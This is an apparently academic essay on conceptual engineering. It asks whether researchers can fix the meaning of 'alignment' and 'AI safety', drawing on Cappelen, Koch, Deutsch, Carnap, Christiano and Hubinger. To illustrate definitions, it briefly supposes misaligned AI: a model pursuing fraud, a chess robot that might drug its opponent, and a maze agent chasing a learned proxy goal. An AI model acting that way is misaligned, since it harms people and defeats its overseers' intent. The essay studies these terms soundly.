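Cappelen rejects Cluelessness too. He says we know that "salmon" applies to all salmon and to nothing else, but he thinks a person can be wrong about nearly everything beyond that. In his example, someone overhears talk of "Nancy" and assumes Nancy is a person, when the name refers to a mathematical object. If she intends to use the name as the others do, she is talking about the mathematical object, and everything she believes about it is false.

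For someone who wants to redefine "aligned", the Schroeters' argument is stronger than Cappelen's. Knowing that "aligned" applies to aligned systems doesn't help anyone decide whether it applies to the telephone-scam model. An engineer needs to know more, and people usually do, since they can list typical cases and say which are doubtful. But Cappelen has another reply that doesn't depend on who is right about Nancy. He says that even if every speaker must have a few true beliefs about what a word refers to, those beliefs differ between speakers, don't fix the word's meaning for the community, and give nobody control over it. This seems right. Even if the Schroeters have refuted the claim that meaning is inscrutable, meaning still depends on billions of speech events.

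### Koch's collective long-range control

Koch accepts externalism for the sake of argument but denies that it rules out control over meaning. He thinks Cappelen never says clearly enough what control is. A person has immediate control over raising her arm, because she can do it in one go. She has only long-range control over her weight, because changing it takes many separate actions over a long time. A group can also control something that no member controls, as voters do when they decide an election. Koch says that a group has collective long-range control over an outcome if enough of its members can take a series of actions, perhaps over a long period, that will probably bring it about. For example, no one person can meet a climate target, but humanity can over decades, and most people think that is reason enough to try.

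Koch extends Putnam's story to show that we have this kind of control over words. Mary arrives on Twin Earth from Earth in 1750, sees a lake and wrongly says that there is water even here. She then settles on Twin Earth with other people from home, and for the rest of her life she drinks the local liquid, washes in it and calls it "water". When she says as an old woman that the lake is full of water, Koch thinks she is right, because at some point her word came to refer to the local liquid.

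Kripke's chain of speakers doesn't easily explain this, because Mary always meant to use the word as she had learned it. Koch turns to two later versions of the theory. Gareth Evans held that a name refers to whatever is the main source of the information a speaker associates with it. Michael Devitt held something similar but allowed for degrees. If 70 per cent of the information Mary associates with "water" comes from H2O and 30 per cent from XYZ, her word refers partly to each, in those proportions. The balance shifts towards XYZ as she spends more years on Twin Earth. The same kind of shift seems to have happened to "Madagascar", which once named part of the African mainland and now names an island.

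Koch argues that people could change a word's meaning on purpose. Suppose Mary's crew discover that the local liquid on Twin Earth is XYZ and agree to make "water" mean that. Their agreement doesn't change the word's meaning immediately, and Mary couldn't change it if the others refused to go along. But if scientists, doctors and parents there all use the word for XYZ, new associations will gradually replace the old ones.

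Words like "aligned" also face what philosophers call the "qua problem", which Koch discusses. Someone who points at an echidna to explain a word is also pointing at a mammal and a vertebrate, so pointing alone doesn't settle which of these the word means. Similarly, a chatbot that people call "aligned" may do what its users ask, try to do what its operator wants, and have no plans to seize power, so calling it aligned doesn't settle which of these the word means. Koch follows Devitt and Kim Sterelny's suggestion that the descriptions people associate with a word settle which meaning it has. If so, researchers who want the narrow sense of "aligned" have to change how people describe aligned systems, as well as which systems they call aligned.

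Koch's account readily explains the unplanned change in "alignment" after GPT-3. Researchers who fine-tuned chat models called the results "aligned", and people's associations with the word came increasingly from chat models. The example also shows that the mechanism doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. People who want to change a word's meaning can add their own uses of it, but everyone else's uses count too.

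The climate comparison therefore helps Cappelen as well as Koch. Humanity controls its emissions in the sense that they would fall if enough people acted. A campaign group doesn't control them, and Koch's definition doesn't require that anybody be able to bring that about. English speakers as a whole may control the meaning of "safety" in the same sense, but the few thousand who would like to change it don't. Cappelen denied significant control to groups as well as individuals, so Koch has shown that Cappelen went too far. But a research community learns from Koch only that its plan would work if enough other people joined in.

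### Thomasson's norms

Amie Thomasson (2021) questions the picture of meaning that Koch and Cappelen share. In *Conceptual engineering*, she argues that Cappelen's idea of meanings as deeply hidden facts is itself a proposal about how to use the word "meaning", and a bad one for this purpose. In the everyday sense, most of us know what "desk" means but not what "muniment" means, teachers can correct a child who gets a word wrong, and historians of language can trace how a word has changed.

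Thomasson suggests that we think of words as artifacts, like forks. People made them, they serve purposes, and there are norms for using them. A word's meaning consists largely of norms for when we may apply it and what we may conclude when we do. People once called almost anything that lived in the sea a "fish". Biologists now apply the word only to cold-blooded vertebrates with gills, so they can infer from it how an animal breathes and reproduces.

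If meanings are norms, we can learn how to change them from research on how other social norms change. Thomasson relies on Cristina Bicchieri and Hugo Mercier, who say that a social norm depends on two expectations: that other people will behave a certain way, and that they think we should too and may punish us if we don't. Speakers who break linguistic norms get corrected, laughed at or, in academic life, rejected by reviewers. To change a norm, people have to change both expectations. Public argument, government orders and a few admired trendsetters can help, as long as the new norm isn't too far from the old one.

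Thomasson's example of a successful change is "homophobic". The psychologist George Weinberg introduced the term in 1969 for a heterosexual man's fear that others might think he was gay, and by 1971 another writer was using it for an aversion to homosexuality. The word was easy to understand, and because it sounded medical, it suggested that the aversion was what needed treatment. But the word was new, and its meaning had shifted within two years, so it is weak evidence that people can deliberately change the meaning of an established word.

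Her other example comes from Cappelen, who points out that even the US Supreme Court, with the police behind it, failed to change the meaning of "person" by ruling that corporations are persons. Thomasson replies that the change was too far from ordinary usage, so the court only created a technical legal sense alongside the ordinary one. This is plausible, but it explains the failure after the fact. Until somebody can measure how far a proposed meaning is from the current one, "too far" may just mean that the proposal failed.

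Thomasson's account deals with the worry that meanings are hidden, because people can observe norms and often tell when they are changing. But it doesn't do much about the difficulty of reaching everyone whose expectations sustain a norm, and there may be a great many of them. Thomasson thinks that changing norms may be difficult and that we need to study how to do it, but that it is sometimes too important to give up on. Cappelen could agree with most of that.

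### The drift of "AI safety"

The history of "AI safety" seems to support Cappelen's view. The people who chose the term for its breadth, the campaigners who widened it further and the opponents who tied it to "wokeness" all influenced its meaning, but none of them could make it keep the meaning they wanted.

The case fits Cappelen's claim that no one controls meaning much better than his claim that the causes of changes in meaning are inscrutable. The two histories of the term differ on which sense came first, as he would expect, but the main causes of the drift are fairly clear. Even people who foresaw the drift would have had trouble stopping it.

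In *The role of concepts in fixing language*, Sawyer agrees with Cappelen that theorists won't be entirely in control, but she distinguishes deliberate improvement from "mere semantic drift". "Meat", for example, used to mean food in general, and when its meaning drifted, people ended up talking about something else. In a successful improvement, she thinks, people go on talking about the same topic. Whether "AI safety" merely drifted depends on whom one asks. A researcher who works on extinction risk may think the conversation has moved to another subject, while someone who wanted the broader sense will say it was always about preventing harm from AI.

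The drift doesn't refute Koch or Thomasson, however, because neither would expect a small group to preserve its preferred meaning of a common English word while governments, companies and journalists used it differently. And by David Krueger's account, the choice of a broad name partly succeeded. Since all three philosophers can explain this case, it is poor evidence for any one of their views.

### What would count against the view

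If Cappelen is right, announcing a definition of "AI safety" or "alignment" should make little difference to how most people use the term a few years later. Carefully planned campaigns should work only slightly better than careless ones. When a word's meaning does change, the new meaning should often be one that nobody intended. The more kinds of people use a word, the less influence any of them is likely to have over its meaning.

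The view that no one controls meaning is compatible with occasional successes. If enough people propose new meanings, a few will succeed by luck, and some will have proposed a change that was already under way. Evidence against the view would have to come from a record of attempts in which people said beforehand what they wanted a word to mean, who should use it that way and by when. Researchers could then sample papers or news reports from before and after each attempt, and compare those words with similar ones that nobody tried to change. If the planned changes happened much more often than similar changes in the comparison words, and began after the campaigns did, that would be strong evidence against the view.

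Successful forecasts would be less of a problem for him. If historians of language could reliably predict which proposed meanings would catch on, the process would not be inscrutable, but they might still be unable to control it, just as astronomers can predict eclipses without controlling them.

The strongest form of Cappelen's view is hard to test. If everyone could use a word in a new way and still be wrong about what it means, no survey of usage can show that its meaning has changed. A defender could say of any successful campaign that people are now just making the same mistake. The view is testable only if it is about how people use and understand words. Research communities lose little by treating it that way, because they want readers and officials to understand them.

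The view that no one controls meaning is most convincing for words that the public uses. Cappelen's figure of billions of speech events fits "safety", but not a term that a few hundred specialists use in papers they send to one another. One person could read most of the writing that uses such a term.

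## The view that specialists can define terms for themselves

A few hundred specialists who use the same term can read and argue about one another's papers, so they should find it easier to agree on a meaning than the whole public would. They may also have an advantage if everybody else takes the meaning of a technical word from them.

### Gold and the people who can test it

Putnam thought that everyone to whom gold matters has to learn the word "gold", but that they don't all have to learn how to recognise the metal. Most people who buy a wedding ring couldn't tell gold from fool's gold, so they rely on people who can. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour, and thought it depended on an ordinary division of labour, in which testing gold is some people's job.

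Externalism therefore seems to help experts change what words mean. If the public applies a word to whatever the experts apply it to, someone who wants to change its meaning only has to persuade the experts. Cappelen, however, concludes from externalism that nobody controls meaning. The philosopher Sally Haslanger argues that externalism justifies the counterintuitive consequences of her proposed revisions, because an externalist expects people to be wrong sometimes about what their own words apply to.

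Still, a chemist who tests a ring is finding out whether it is gold, and she has no say in the answer. Deutsch similarly thinks "tomatoes are fruit" was true all along and that people discovered it. In his view, someone who says tomatoes don't belong in a fruit salad because they aren't fruit is saying something false, though her listeners know what she means. This kind of discovery seems impossible for "aligned". People who disagree about whether the telephone-scam model is aligned can agree about everything the model does, so no test would show which of them was right. To settle the question, researchers would need the authority to decide what the word means, which Putnam never gave experts on gold.

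In *Reference without Deference*, Cappelen and Deutsch deny that sharing a meaning depends on deference. They point out that the word "deference" appears in neither Putnam's paper nor Burge's. They think people have confused believing what experts say about arthritis, which is sensible but has nothing to do with meaning, with wanting one's word to refer to whatever the experts refer to. Someone who thinks religious gurus are the real authorities on arthritis doesn't defer to doctors in either way, but he is still talking about arthritis when he uses the word.

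They also ask who counts as an expert. A leading specialist on the disease may speak only Mandarin and never have heard the English word. A linguist may know the word's history but nothing about joints. Even an English-speaking doctor might understand the disease perfectly and use the word carelessly, perhaps because English is her second language. If only doctors who use the word correctly count as experts, the word must already have a correct use, so the experts can't be the ones who determine it.

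Their argument is strong against the idea that people must defer to experts in order to mean the same thing. It is less of a problem for a research community, which mostly wants journalists and officials to look up its definitions and follow them. People can choose to do that whichever theory of meaning is right. The question of who the experts are is harder for researchers to avoid.

### A sense of one's own

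A more modest version of the view doesn't require the public to adopt the specialists' usage. Mark Pinder thinks Haslanger and Cappelen both give externalism too much weight. In *Conceptual Engineering, Metasemantic Externalism and Speaker-Meaning*, he argues that externalism is mainly a claim about standing meaning, so it has little bearing on conceptual engineers, who he thinks should try to change speaker-meaning. If he is right, a group of specialists can have its own sense of "aligned" as soon as its members make clear what they mean and understand one another.

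Even Deutsch accepts that specialists can give a new word whatever meaning they like. His example comes from the philosopher Jennifer Nado, who stipulated that a "brollop" is a desk chair with five legs. Because the word had no earlier meaning, her stipulation made it true that brollops are chairs. Economists also defined a new term, and a more useful one, when they introduced "gross domestic product".

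Specialists can also add a technical sense to a word that already has a meaning. The law may define an adult as anyone who has reached 18. In ordinary conversation, a seventeen-year-old can still be a borderline adult, though an official registering voters will say that she is definitely not one. Philosophers use "credence" in a technical sense, and the word also keeps its ordinary meaning.

### Deutsch's dilemma and Koch's reply

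Deutsch makes these concessions as part of his dilemma. He imagines publishing a paper declaring that "dog" will mean cats for all time. His followers say that dogs purr, and their followers copy them. They understand each other and confuse everyone else, but he thinks the English word still applies only to dogs. He objects that nobody knows how many speakers it would take to change an established meaning deliberately, how often they would have to use the word in the new way, or for how long.

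Conceptual engineers who want only to introduce a technical term or change what they themselves mean by a word can do so at once. But Deutsch says this is not a new method, because philosophers have always defined technical terms. He thinks the hard part is finding something that deserves a name. The economist who first saw that gross domestic product would help to explain growth had an insight, and choosing a label for it was a matter of convenience.

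Deutsch accepts externalism and, unlike Cappelen, doesn't blame it for the difficulty. He thinks the same difficulty arises on any theory that makes standing meaning depend on more than what some group of speakers intends. Suppose a name meant whatever description most of its users associated with it. Even if a large group decided that "Einstein" was a synonym for "the inventor of the atomic bomb", the name would keep its old meaning as long as most users still associated the old description with it.

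Koch, in *There is no dilemma for conceptual engineering*, agrees that introducing technical terms is nothing very new. But he thinks Deutsch has overlooked the project of persuading the other members of one's group to use an existing word in a new way, which is neither trivial nor hopeless. People in an academic debate need to know what the others intend to say, and this is much easier if they all intend the same thing by their main terms. Some ways of using a term are also better for research than others, so a field can have good reasons to argue about them.

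Koch also defends trying to change the existing meanings of words. He repeats that a large enough group can do it by using a word in the new way for long enough. Deutsch had objected that nobody can tell in advance whether such a plan will work, since people may not join in or may misapply the word. Koch replies that the same is true of marriages and peace treaties, and people have good reasons to attempt both. He adds that anyone who thinks no amount of new usage could change a word's meaning denies that meaning has any connection with use.

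Koch's comparison with marriage shows that uncertainty alone is no reason to give up, but it doesn't show that the odds are good. A couple who marry can talk to everyone whose cooperation they need, whereas a group that wants to change the public meaning of "aligned" cannot. Koch is more convincing about small groups, but he says more about why researchers should want a shared meaning than about how to get rivals to accept one. Deutsch (2021) maintained in *Still the same dilemma for conceptual engineers* that the dilemma survived Koch's objections. The recent history of "alignment" is a good test of their disagreement, because a respected specialist proposed a clear definition to a small community.

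### Christiano's definition

In an essay published on 7 April 2018, Paul Christiano wrote that when he called an AI system, A, aligned with an operator, H, he meant that "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He compared an aligned system to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to help. Such an assistant will sometimes misunderstand what H wants. Teaching her more about H would make her a better assistant but not a more aligned one, because "aligned" describes her motives, not her knowledge or ability.

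Christiano said he spelled out his definition because it was significantly narrower than some others. He had no strong view about whether "alignment" should refer to this problem or to something else, but he thought some term had to refer to it, so that people could separate it from problems such as working out what humans want. His aim was therefore close to what Deutsch considers easy, since he had picked out a property he thought important and wanted a label for it.

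When the AI Alignment Forum, an online forum for this kind of research, republished the essay, Wei Dai, a regular participant, objected to Christiano's use of the name "AI alignment". Dai liked separating a system's motivation from its competence, although he disagreed with Christiano about which problems were urgent. He objected to the name because he thought other people, such as those at MIRI, had already been using it in a broader sense. Even when it was clear that he was using Christiano's definition, saying "AI alignment" made him feel that he was implicitly accepting Christiano's priorities.

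Dai's second complaint is a problem for Deutsch's claim that changing speaker-meaning is trivial. Dai understood the definition, so by Pinder's standard the stipulation had succeeded. He still didn't want to talk that way because "alignment", unlike "brollop", was also the name of the whole field's problem, and whoever defined it seemed to be deciding what the field was for.

Christiano answered that the clash didn't worry him much. He thought his definition mainly left out work on containing a system, such as locking it in a secure box, and that essentially all of MIRI's research seemed to fit within the narrower sense. But he later settled on "intent alignment" as the name for the property he had defined. According to Dai, he switched because of their discussion. When the podcast host Daniel Filan asked him in December 2021 what alignment was, Christiano began to define "alignment", added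 "a little bit more specifically, we could say intent alignment", and then gave the same definition as in 2018.

The longer name made clear whose definition was meant, but it didn't make the definition precise. One reviewer on the forum described a system that infers what people want from their behaviour. If its assumptions about human behaviour are bad enough, it may infer and pursue a completely wrong goal. It might be trying to do what its user wants and be mistaken about what that is, or it might be trying to do something else. The reviewer couldn't see where to draw the line and suspected that the answer depended on how people interpreted the system. A stipulated definition is as vague as the words in it, and "trying" is quite a vague word.

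In 2023, Dai and Christiano still disagreed about what "AI alignment" had first meant. Dai said the term had clearly had a broader meaning than Christiano's, though not a very precise one. He relied partly on a page where Yudkowsky defined alignment as the whole topic of how to develop advanced AI so that running it produces good outcomes in the real world. Christiano at first thought the page was too late to count. He accepted it as evidence of early broad usage after finding that it was older than he had assumed, but agreed only that some people had used the term that way. He pointed out that Yudkowsky himself, in an early talk, had spoken of a robot whose goals were misaligned with ours, which sounded like the narrow sense.

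In another exchange, Dai argued that researchers should collectively return to what he took to be the original definition, and use a term such as "AI x-safety" where the risk of confusion was too great. Christiano thought Yudkowsky's definition was extremely bad because nearly everyone who works on AI believes their work will help it produce good outcomes, and so would count as doing alignment research, including people who make systems more capable. He said that anyone who defined the word so broadly couldn't complain when it came to mean anything at all.

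Dai is right that the broad usage existed early, as Christiano conceded, and Christiano is right that it is a poor definition. But neither fact settles what the word means now. Dai's proposal would work only if the whole field accepted an early definition as binding, and Christiano, who was there at the time, didn't.

### Hubinger's terms for inner alignment

The researcher Evan Hubinger had a better starting position than Christiano, because the terms he wanted to clarify were largely his own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) had openly introduced "mesa-optimization" as a new word for the situation in which a trained model is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches for ways to achieve some goal. The paper also distinguished "outer alignment", which is about whether the developers chose a good objective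 to train for, from "inner alignment", which is about whether the system's own goal matches that objective. Inner alignment could fail if, for example, developers train a system to find the exit of a maze and every training maze has a green arrow at the exit. The system may learn to look for green arrows, and it will then do well in training but go wrong in a new maze where the arrow is somewhere else.

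By the following year, people were using the terms in different ways. In *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*, posted on the AI Alignment Forum that November, Hubinger (2020) wrote that he had seen a lot of confusion about them and set out a system of definitions. His definitions, simplified, are as follows.

| Term | Hubinger's definition | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Impact alignment** | The system does nothing that people would judge bad or dangerous | It does something harmful, for whatever reason |
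| **Intent alignment** | If the system pursued its apparent goal perfectly, it would be impact aligned | Its apparent goal is to defraud people |
| **Outer alignment** | Any model that did perfectly on the training objective would be intent aligned | Developers train a model to make as many paperclips as possible |
| **Objective robustness** | Perfect pursuit of the system's apparent goal would fit the objective it was trained on | It heads for the green arrow and ignores the exit |
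| **Inner alignment** | The same, for the goal that a mesa-optimiser is searching for ways to achieve | It plans a route to the green arrow |
| **Capability robustness** | The system still pursues its apparent goal well in unfamiliar settings | It heads for the exit and gets lost in a larger maze |

Under these definitions, an inner-aligned mesa-optimiser has objective robustness. Outer alignment and objective robustness together guarantee intent alignment, and intent alignment and capability robustness together guarantee impact alignment. Hubinger could therefore show that researchers had been wrong to split the whole problem into outer and inner alignment, since a system could have both and still do harm through incompetence.

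Hubinger's system of terms also gave "intent alignment" a second meaning. For Christiano, a system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. Hubinger's definition instead requires that the system's apparent goal wouldn't lead to anything people would judge bad. The telephone-scam model is intent-aligned only in Christiano's sense, because pursuing its goal perfectly would mean committing fraud. Specialists had adopted the new phrase partly to escape an ambiguity in "alignment", but the same ambiguity returned within about two years.

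The comments on *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* show how much work it takes to define terms clearly. One reader asked whether a system could stop being intent aligned just by becoming more powerful. In his example, a weak robot that wants to beat him at chess will make good chess moves, but a stronger one might drug his tea. Hubinger changed the definition in response. Another reader noticed that intent alignment and outer alignment now depended on each other, so Hubinger changed it again. Someone else found the definitions confusing and wanted them in mathematical notation. Rohin Shah, whose newsletter had helped to spread "AI alignment", was glad to see the definitions made clear, especially because he usually used the terms differently, but he didn't offer to change his own usage.

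*Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* improved the definitions but did not end the confusion. Later posts that refer to it include "Re-Define Intent Alignment?" (July 2021), "Clarifying the confusion around inner alignment" (May 2022) and "Inner alignment: what are we pointing at?" (September 2022). This list somewhat overstates the trouble, because people who are happy with a definition seldom write a post about it. But a newcomer to the field described the practical effect in *Levels of goals and alignment*. When people gave him an example of inner misalignment, he would wonder how they knew there was a mesa-optimiser, and he found out only much later that they had been using the term differently.

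In one discussion, a participant agreed that it made a lot of sense to defer to Hubinger, since he had coined "inner alignment" and had meant it narrowly. But the participant had recently seen several high-status people use it more generally, for any system that stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal, and he was starting to think it was too late to keep the narrow meaning. This case was about as favourable to specialists as one could hope for, because the term was new and its inventor was active in the community and had published a careful definition. People were willing to defer to him, but they were also willing to defer to other prominent researchers who used the term differently.

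### Which experts?

Experts can fix the meaning of a word for other people only if those people recognise one body of experts and the experts roughly agree. The word "gold" meets this condition, since anyone who wants to know whether a ring is gold can ask a jeweller or a chemist and expect the same answer. Putnam said that the division of linguistic labour depends on a division of other kinds of labour, and for "alignment" that other labour is divided awkwardly. Some people train chat models to follow instructions, some study the social effects of deployed systems, and some try to prevent a future system from taking over. Each group is expert at its own job and can call that job alignment.

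Cappelen and Deutsch's question about who the experts are is therefore harder to answer for "alignment" than for "arthritis". Patients can identify a specialist in joint disease by her training and results without first settling exactly what "arthritis" means. But nobody can identify the leading experts on alignment without first deciding which kind of alignment to ask about. An official who wants to defer to experts will probably follow whichever one he happens to ask. Researchers can't solve this by defining the term more carefully, because the experts who disagree already have careful definitions.

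De Brabanter and Leclercq, in *From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement*, distinguish two kinds of dispute about where a word gets its meaning. In one, people agree on the kind of deference the word calls for but disagree about the exact source of its meaning. In the other, they disagree about the kind of deference. Dai and Christiano seem to have had both. They argued about which early uses of "alignment" counted, as if the word's first users had some authority. But Christiano also said that the history didn't really matter, except when somebody wrote another post complaining that the word had drifted. Finding an older document can help people who disagree about the source, but only if they agree that old documents matter.

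### Was "intent alignment" a success?

Christiano said he wanted some term for the problem of getting a system to try to do the right thing, and "intent alignment" has become that term. Other people have used it too, including some who doubt that intent alignment is enough. In posts on the forum and its sister sites in 2022 and 2023, writers asked whether it would reduce conflict between advanced AI systems, and argued that systems which had it would erode human agency. The label helps critics by giving them a name for the property they think is insufficient, even though Deutsch would class the labelling as mere convenience.

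The phrase "intent aligned" may work better than a redefined "alignment" because people hearing it for the first time can tell that it is a technical term. They can then guess roughly what it means from the word "intent", or ask. Someone who hears "aligned" thinks she already knows what it means, and has no sign that the speaker is using a stipulated sense unless the speaker repeats the definition.

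In his 2018 essay, Christiano had used "alignment" itself in the narrow sense. He later retreated from this by adding a qualifier, while other specialists kept the broad sense. The new phrase was clearer, but "alignment" on its own was still ambiguous. In *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term*, a writer on a related forum complained that people still couldn't agree whether "AI alignment" meant making AI that does what its owners intend or making AI with good goals, and suggested two more new terms. In September 2024, someone on Christiano's own forum was still writing that people confused value alignment with intent alignment.

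The case partly supports both sides of the philosophical argument. Deutsch was right that introducing a new label is easier than giving an old word a new meaning, but wrong to treat agreement on speaker-meaning as trivial, since a few dozen well-informed people failed to reach it. Koch was right that such agreement would be worth having, but Christiano gave up Koch's third option, which was to persuade one's own group to use an old word in a new way. Christiano got a usable term without redefining "alignment", so companies, journalists and officials still use that word as they did before.

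## The view that the old word should be kept and improved

Paul Christiano couldn't get his colleagues to use "alignment" in his narrow sense, but that doesn't show whether they should have adopted it. People who want to keep an old word and improve it treat a new definition as a proposal that they have to defend with reasons, so they need a way to judge which definitions are better. The best-known way comes from Rudolf Carnap.

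### Carnap's four criteria

Carnap used "explication" to mean replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun, 2015) describes how the theorist first makes clear, with examples and in ordinary language, which use of a word she wants to improve. "True", for example, means different things in "true sentence" and "true friend", and the logician Alfred Tarski defined it only for sentences. The theorist then gives explicit rules for using the new concept. No exact concept can perfectly match a vague one, so there may be several adequate replacements and no single correct one.

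Carnap judged a replacement concept by four criteria, all of them matters of degree. The new concept has to be similar enough to the old one that people can use it in most of the same cases, and it has to be more exact. It should be fruitful, by which he meant that it helps people state many general truths, such as laws of nature or mathematical theorems. And it should be as simple as the other criteria allow.

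Carnap's standard example was the replacement of "warmer", which depends on how things feel, with "temperature". Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, explains how "temperature" meets Carnap's criteria for a good replacement. A thing that feels warmer than another usually has a higher temperature, thermometers provide exact rules for using the word, temperature appears in the ideal gas law, and both the rules and the law are simple.

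A new definition can be less similar to the old meaning when the other gains are large enough. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*, a widely accepted modern example is the astronomers' definition of "planet". They had discovered Eris, which is more massive than Pluto, and had no agreed way to decide whether it was a tenth planet. Under the definition they adopted in 2006, a planet must orbit the Sun, be massive enough for gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto lost its status as a planet, but the other eight kept theirs.

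Sometimes a word can be improved by separating its senses. *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap, describes how he did this with "confirm". A scientist who says that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H may mean that H is probable given E, so that P(H | E) is above some threshold. Or she may mean only that E makes H more probable than it was, so that P(H | E) is greater than P(H). Suppose one person in a thousand has a disease, and a positive test raises a patient's chance of having it to one in fifty. The test confirms the disease only in the second sense, because the patient still probably doesn't have it. Carl Hempel had shown that several plausible principles about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap found that some of the principles were true of one sense and some of the other, and separating the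 senses removed the paradox.

Carnap's distinction between two senses of "confirm" is an encouraging precedent for "alignment", which also has several senses that people confuse. But Carnap could define both senses using probability theory, which already existed, and nobody has a comparable theory of what AI systems are trying to do.

### Strawson's objection

The philosopher P. F. Strawson argued in 1963 that explication, which replaces an everyday concept with a scientific one, could not solve most philosophical problems because it only changes the subject. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to a man who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart.

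Pinder thinks philosophers usually make Strawson's objection sound cruder than it was. Strawson argued that we use everyday concepts for many things besides science, such as pleading in court, judging people's characters and describing how things feel, and that philosophical puzzles come from those uses. If the same object feels warm to one person and cold to another, we may wonder whether it is really either, and telling us its temperature doesn't answer the question. Strawson also thought that solving a puzzle required explaining how we came to be puzzled, which a new concept doesn't do by itself.

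Carnap replied that many traditional problems arise only because ordinary language is vague and ambiguous. He thought a problem that disappears when stated more exactly was never a real problem. He also denied that there was a sharp line between ordinary and scientific language, since exactness had developed gradually.

Carnap's reply works when people lose interest in the old question after hearing the clearer version, but not when they still want an answer. For example, someone who worries that AI systems will help their owners cheat other people won't stop worrying because somebody has defined "aligned" more exactly.

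Pinder also distinguishes full explication, in which theorists stop using the old concept in the relevant work, from partial explication, in which they add the new concept and keep the old one. He thinks either can be appropriate. Astronomers fully replaced their old concept of a planet because it no longer did what they needed. "Intent alignment" is only a partial explication. Researchers still use "alignment" in their theories, so they can still ask all the old questions.

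### What keeps the topic the same

One answer to Strawson is that a new concept stays on the subject if it does the old concept's job. W. V. Quine's example was the ordered pair, which mathematicians use when order matters, as it does with map coordinates. All they need from a pair (x, y) is that it equals another pair (z, w) only when x = z and y = w. Kazimierz Kuratowski defined the pair as the set {{x}, {x, y}}, which meets this condition. Few people would have said beforehand that a pair of map coordinates was a set of sets, but the definition does everything mathematicians need.

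Cappelen names Sally Haslanger, Amie Thomasson and Tim Sundell among the philosophers who think a revised word keeps its topic if it keeps its function. He disagrees, partly because people sometimes revise a word in order to change its function. He says the function of "family" could change a little and people would still be talking about families. He also doubts that words have functions of this kind.

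Cappelen thinks a topic can continue without anything staying the same throughout. Its history and the connections between its stages make it the same topic, just as a law can still be the same law after amendments have changed what it forbids. Whether two people are discussing the same topic also depends partly on the interests of whoever is asking. Suppose "Latino" once purported to name a biological race, and reformers now use it for a social category. Most people would say that the topic is still Latinos, because they have roughly the same people in mind. But Cappelen thinks the social definition would change the subject in a discussion of how medicine tried and failed to identify a biological category.

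The philosopher Tristram McPherson was tempted to accept this as an account of what people ordinarily mean by "same topic", but thought the account might show that the ordinary notion had no theoretical interest. Cappelen answers that people care deeply about disagreements at this level and sometimes go to war over them.

Cappelen's view describes arguments about "alignment" well, since people with different concerns do disagree about whether a new definition has changed the subject. It is little help to researchers who want to predict whether their own definition will change the subject. The appeal to function gives them a test, but they can apply it only if people agree about what the word is for.

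### Three conceptions of AI safety

Reformers can also argue that they are keeping the subject by distinguishing a concept from a conception of it. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) uses justice as an example. Nearly everyone accepts the concept of justice, but people have different conceptions of it because they disagree about things like equality and what people deserve. Someone could likewise reject one conception of AI safety, such as one that depends on a controversial view of AI's place in human history, and still try to develop a better one.

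In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) try to improve the term "AI safety" rather than replace it, a method they describe as conceptual engineering. They say the term matters because the boundaries of a field affect what its researchers read, whom they work with, and which experts governments listen to.

"What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?" defends the Safety Conception, on which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. This includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation as well as work on systems that might escape human control. Some of what people call AI ethics, such as research on who can legitimately hold power, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, or on how AI could improve political representation, would mostly fall outside the field because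 its main aim isn't to reduce harm.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect many researchers to agree with this definition, and they find similar definitions in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, on Wikipedia, and in a document from the US AI Safety Institute. But they borrow from Haslanger a distinction between a group's manifest concept, which its members think they are applying, and its operative concept, which determines how they apply the word in practice. If books are overdue after two weeks under a library's rules, but the staff treat them as overdue only after three, the manifest concept of "overdue" has a two-week limit and the operative concept has a three-week limit.

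Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the concept people actually use is often the Catastrophic Conception, their name for the view that AI safety is only or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems. They quote a 2024 study of the field as a community, in which Ahmed and colleagues described its members as generally interested in preventing catastrophic long-term events. They also quote the AI Alignment Forum, whose foremost stated reason for existing is that misaligned powerful AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced, and Wikipedia, which defines the field broadly but adds that it is particularly concerned with existential risk. These quotations show that the broad definition and the concept in use sometimes differ, but not how often, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini chose them to make the point.

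Other people treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to the Engineering Conception, on which work counts as AI safety only if it uses engineering methods, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are. This definition would exclude proposals to license the training of large models, as well as Nick Bostrom's arguments that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to acquire resources. Harding and Kirk-Giannini have no objection to borrowing lessons from engineers.

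### The case for the broad conception

To choose between the three, Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask what a concept of AI safety is for. They think it should explain why the field's central projects belong together and help reduce the harm AI systems cause. They think a concept affects that harm indirectly, by influencing which projects get priority and whose advice policymakers take.

The Safety Conception explains what the central projects have in common, which is that they aim to reduce harm. Most technical safety research uses existing models, and methods for interpreting a model or training it on human preferences apply to ordinary harms as well as catastrophic ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say it would be arbitrary to exclude such work when it addresses ordinary harms. Excluding it would also hide common causes, since a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions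 because of the text it was trained on. The Engineering Conception leaves out the theoretical work. A conception broader than the Safety Conception would include projects unrelated to preventing harm, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini doubt that anything would unify the result.

For the practical purpose, they imagine three research communities. In the Safe Scenario, people rank projects only by how much they are likely to reduce harm from AI, and policymakers choose experts on the same basis. In the Catastrophic Scenario, only catastrophic harm from future systems counts. In the Engineering Scenario, all harm counts, but only if a project uses engineering methods. In the last two scenarios, some useful projects automatically lose priority and some useful experts go unheard.

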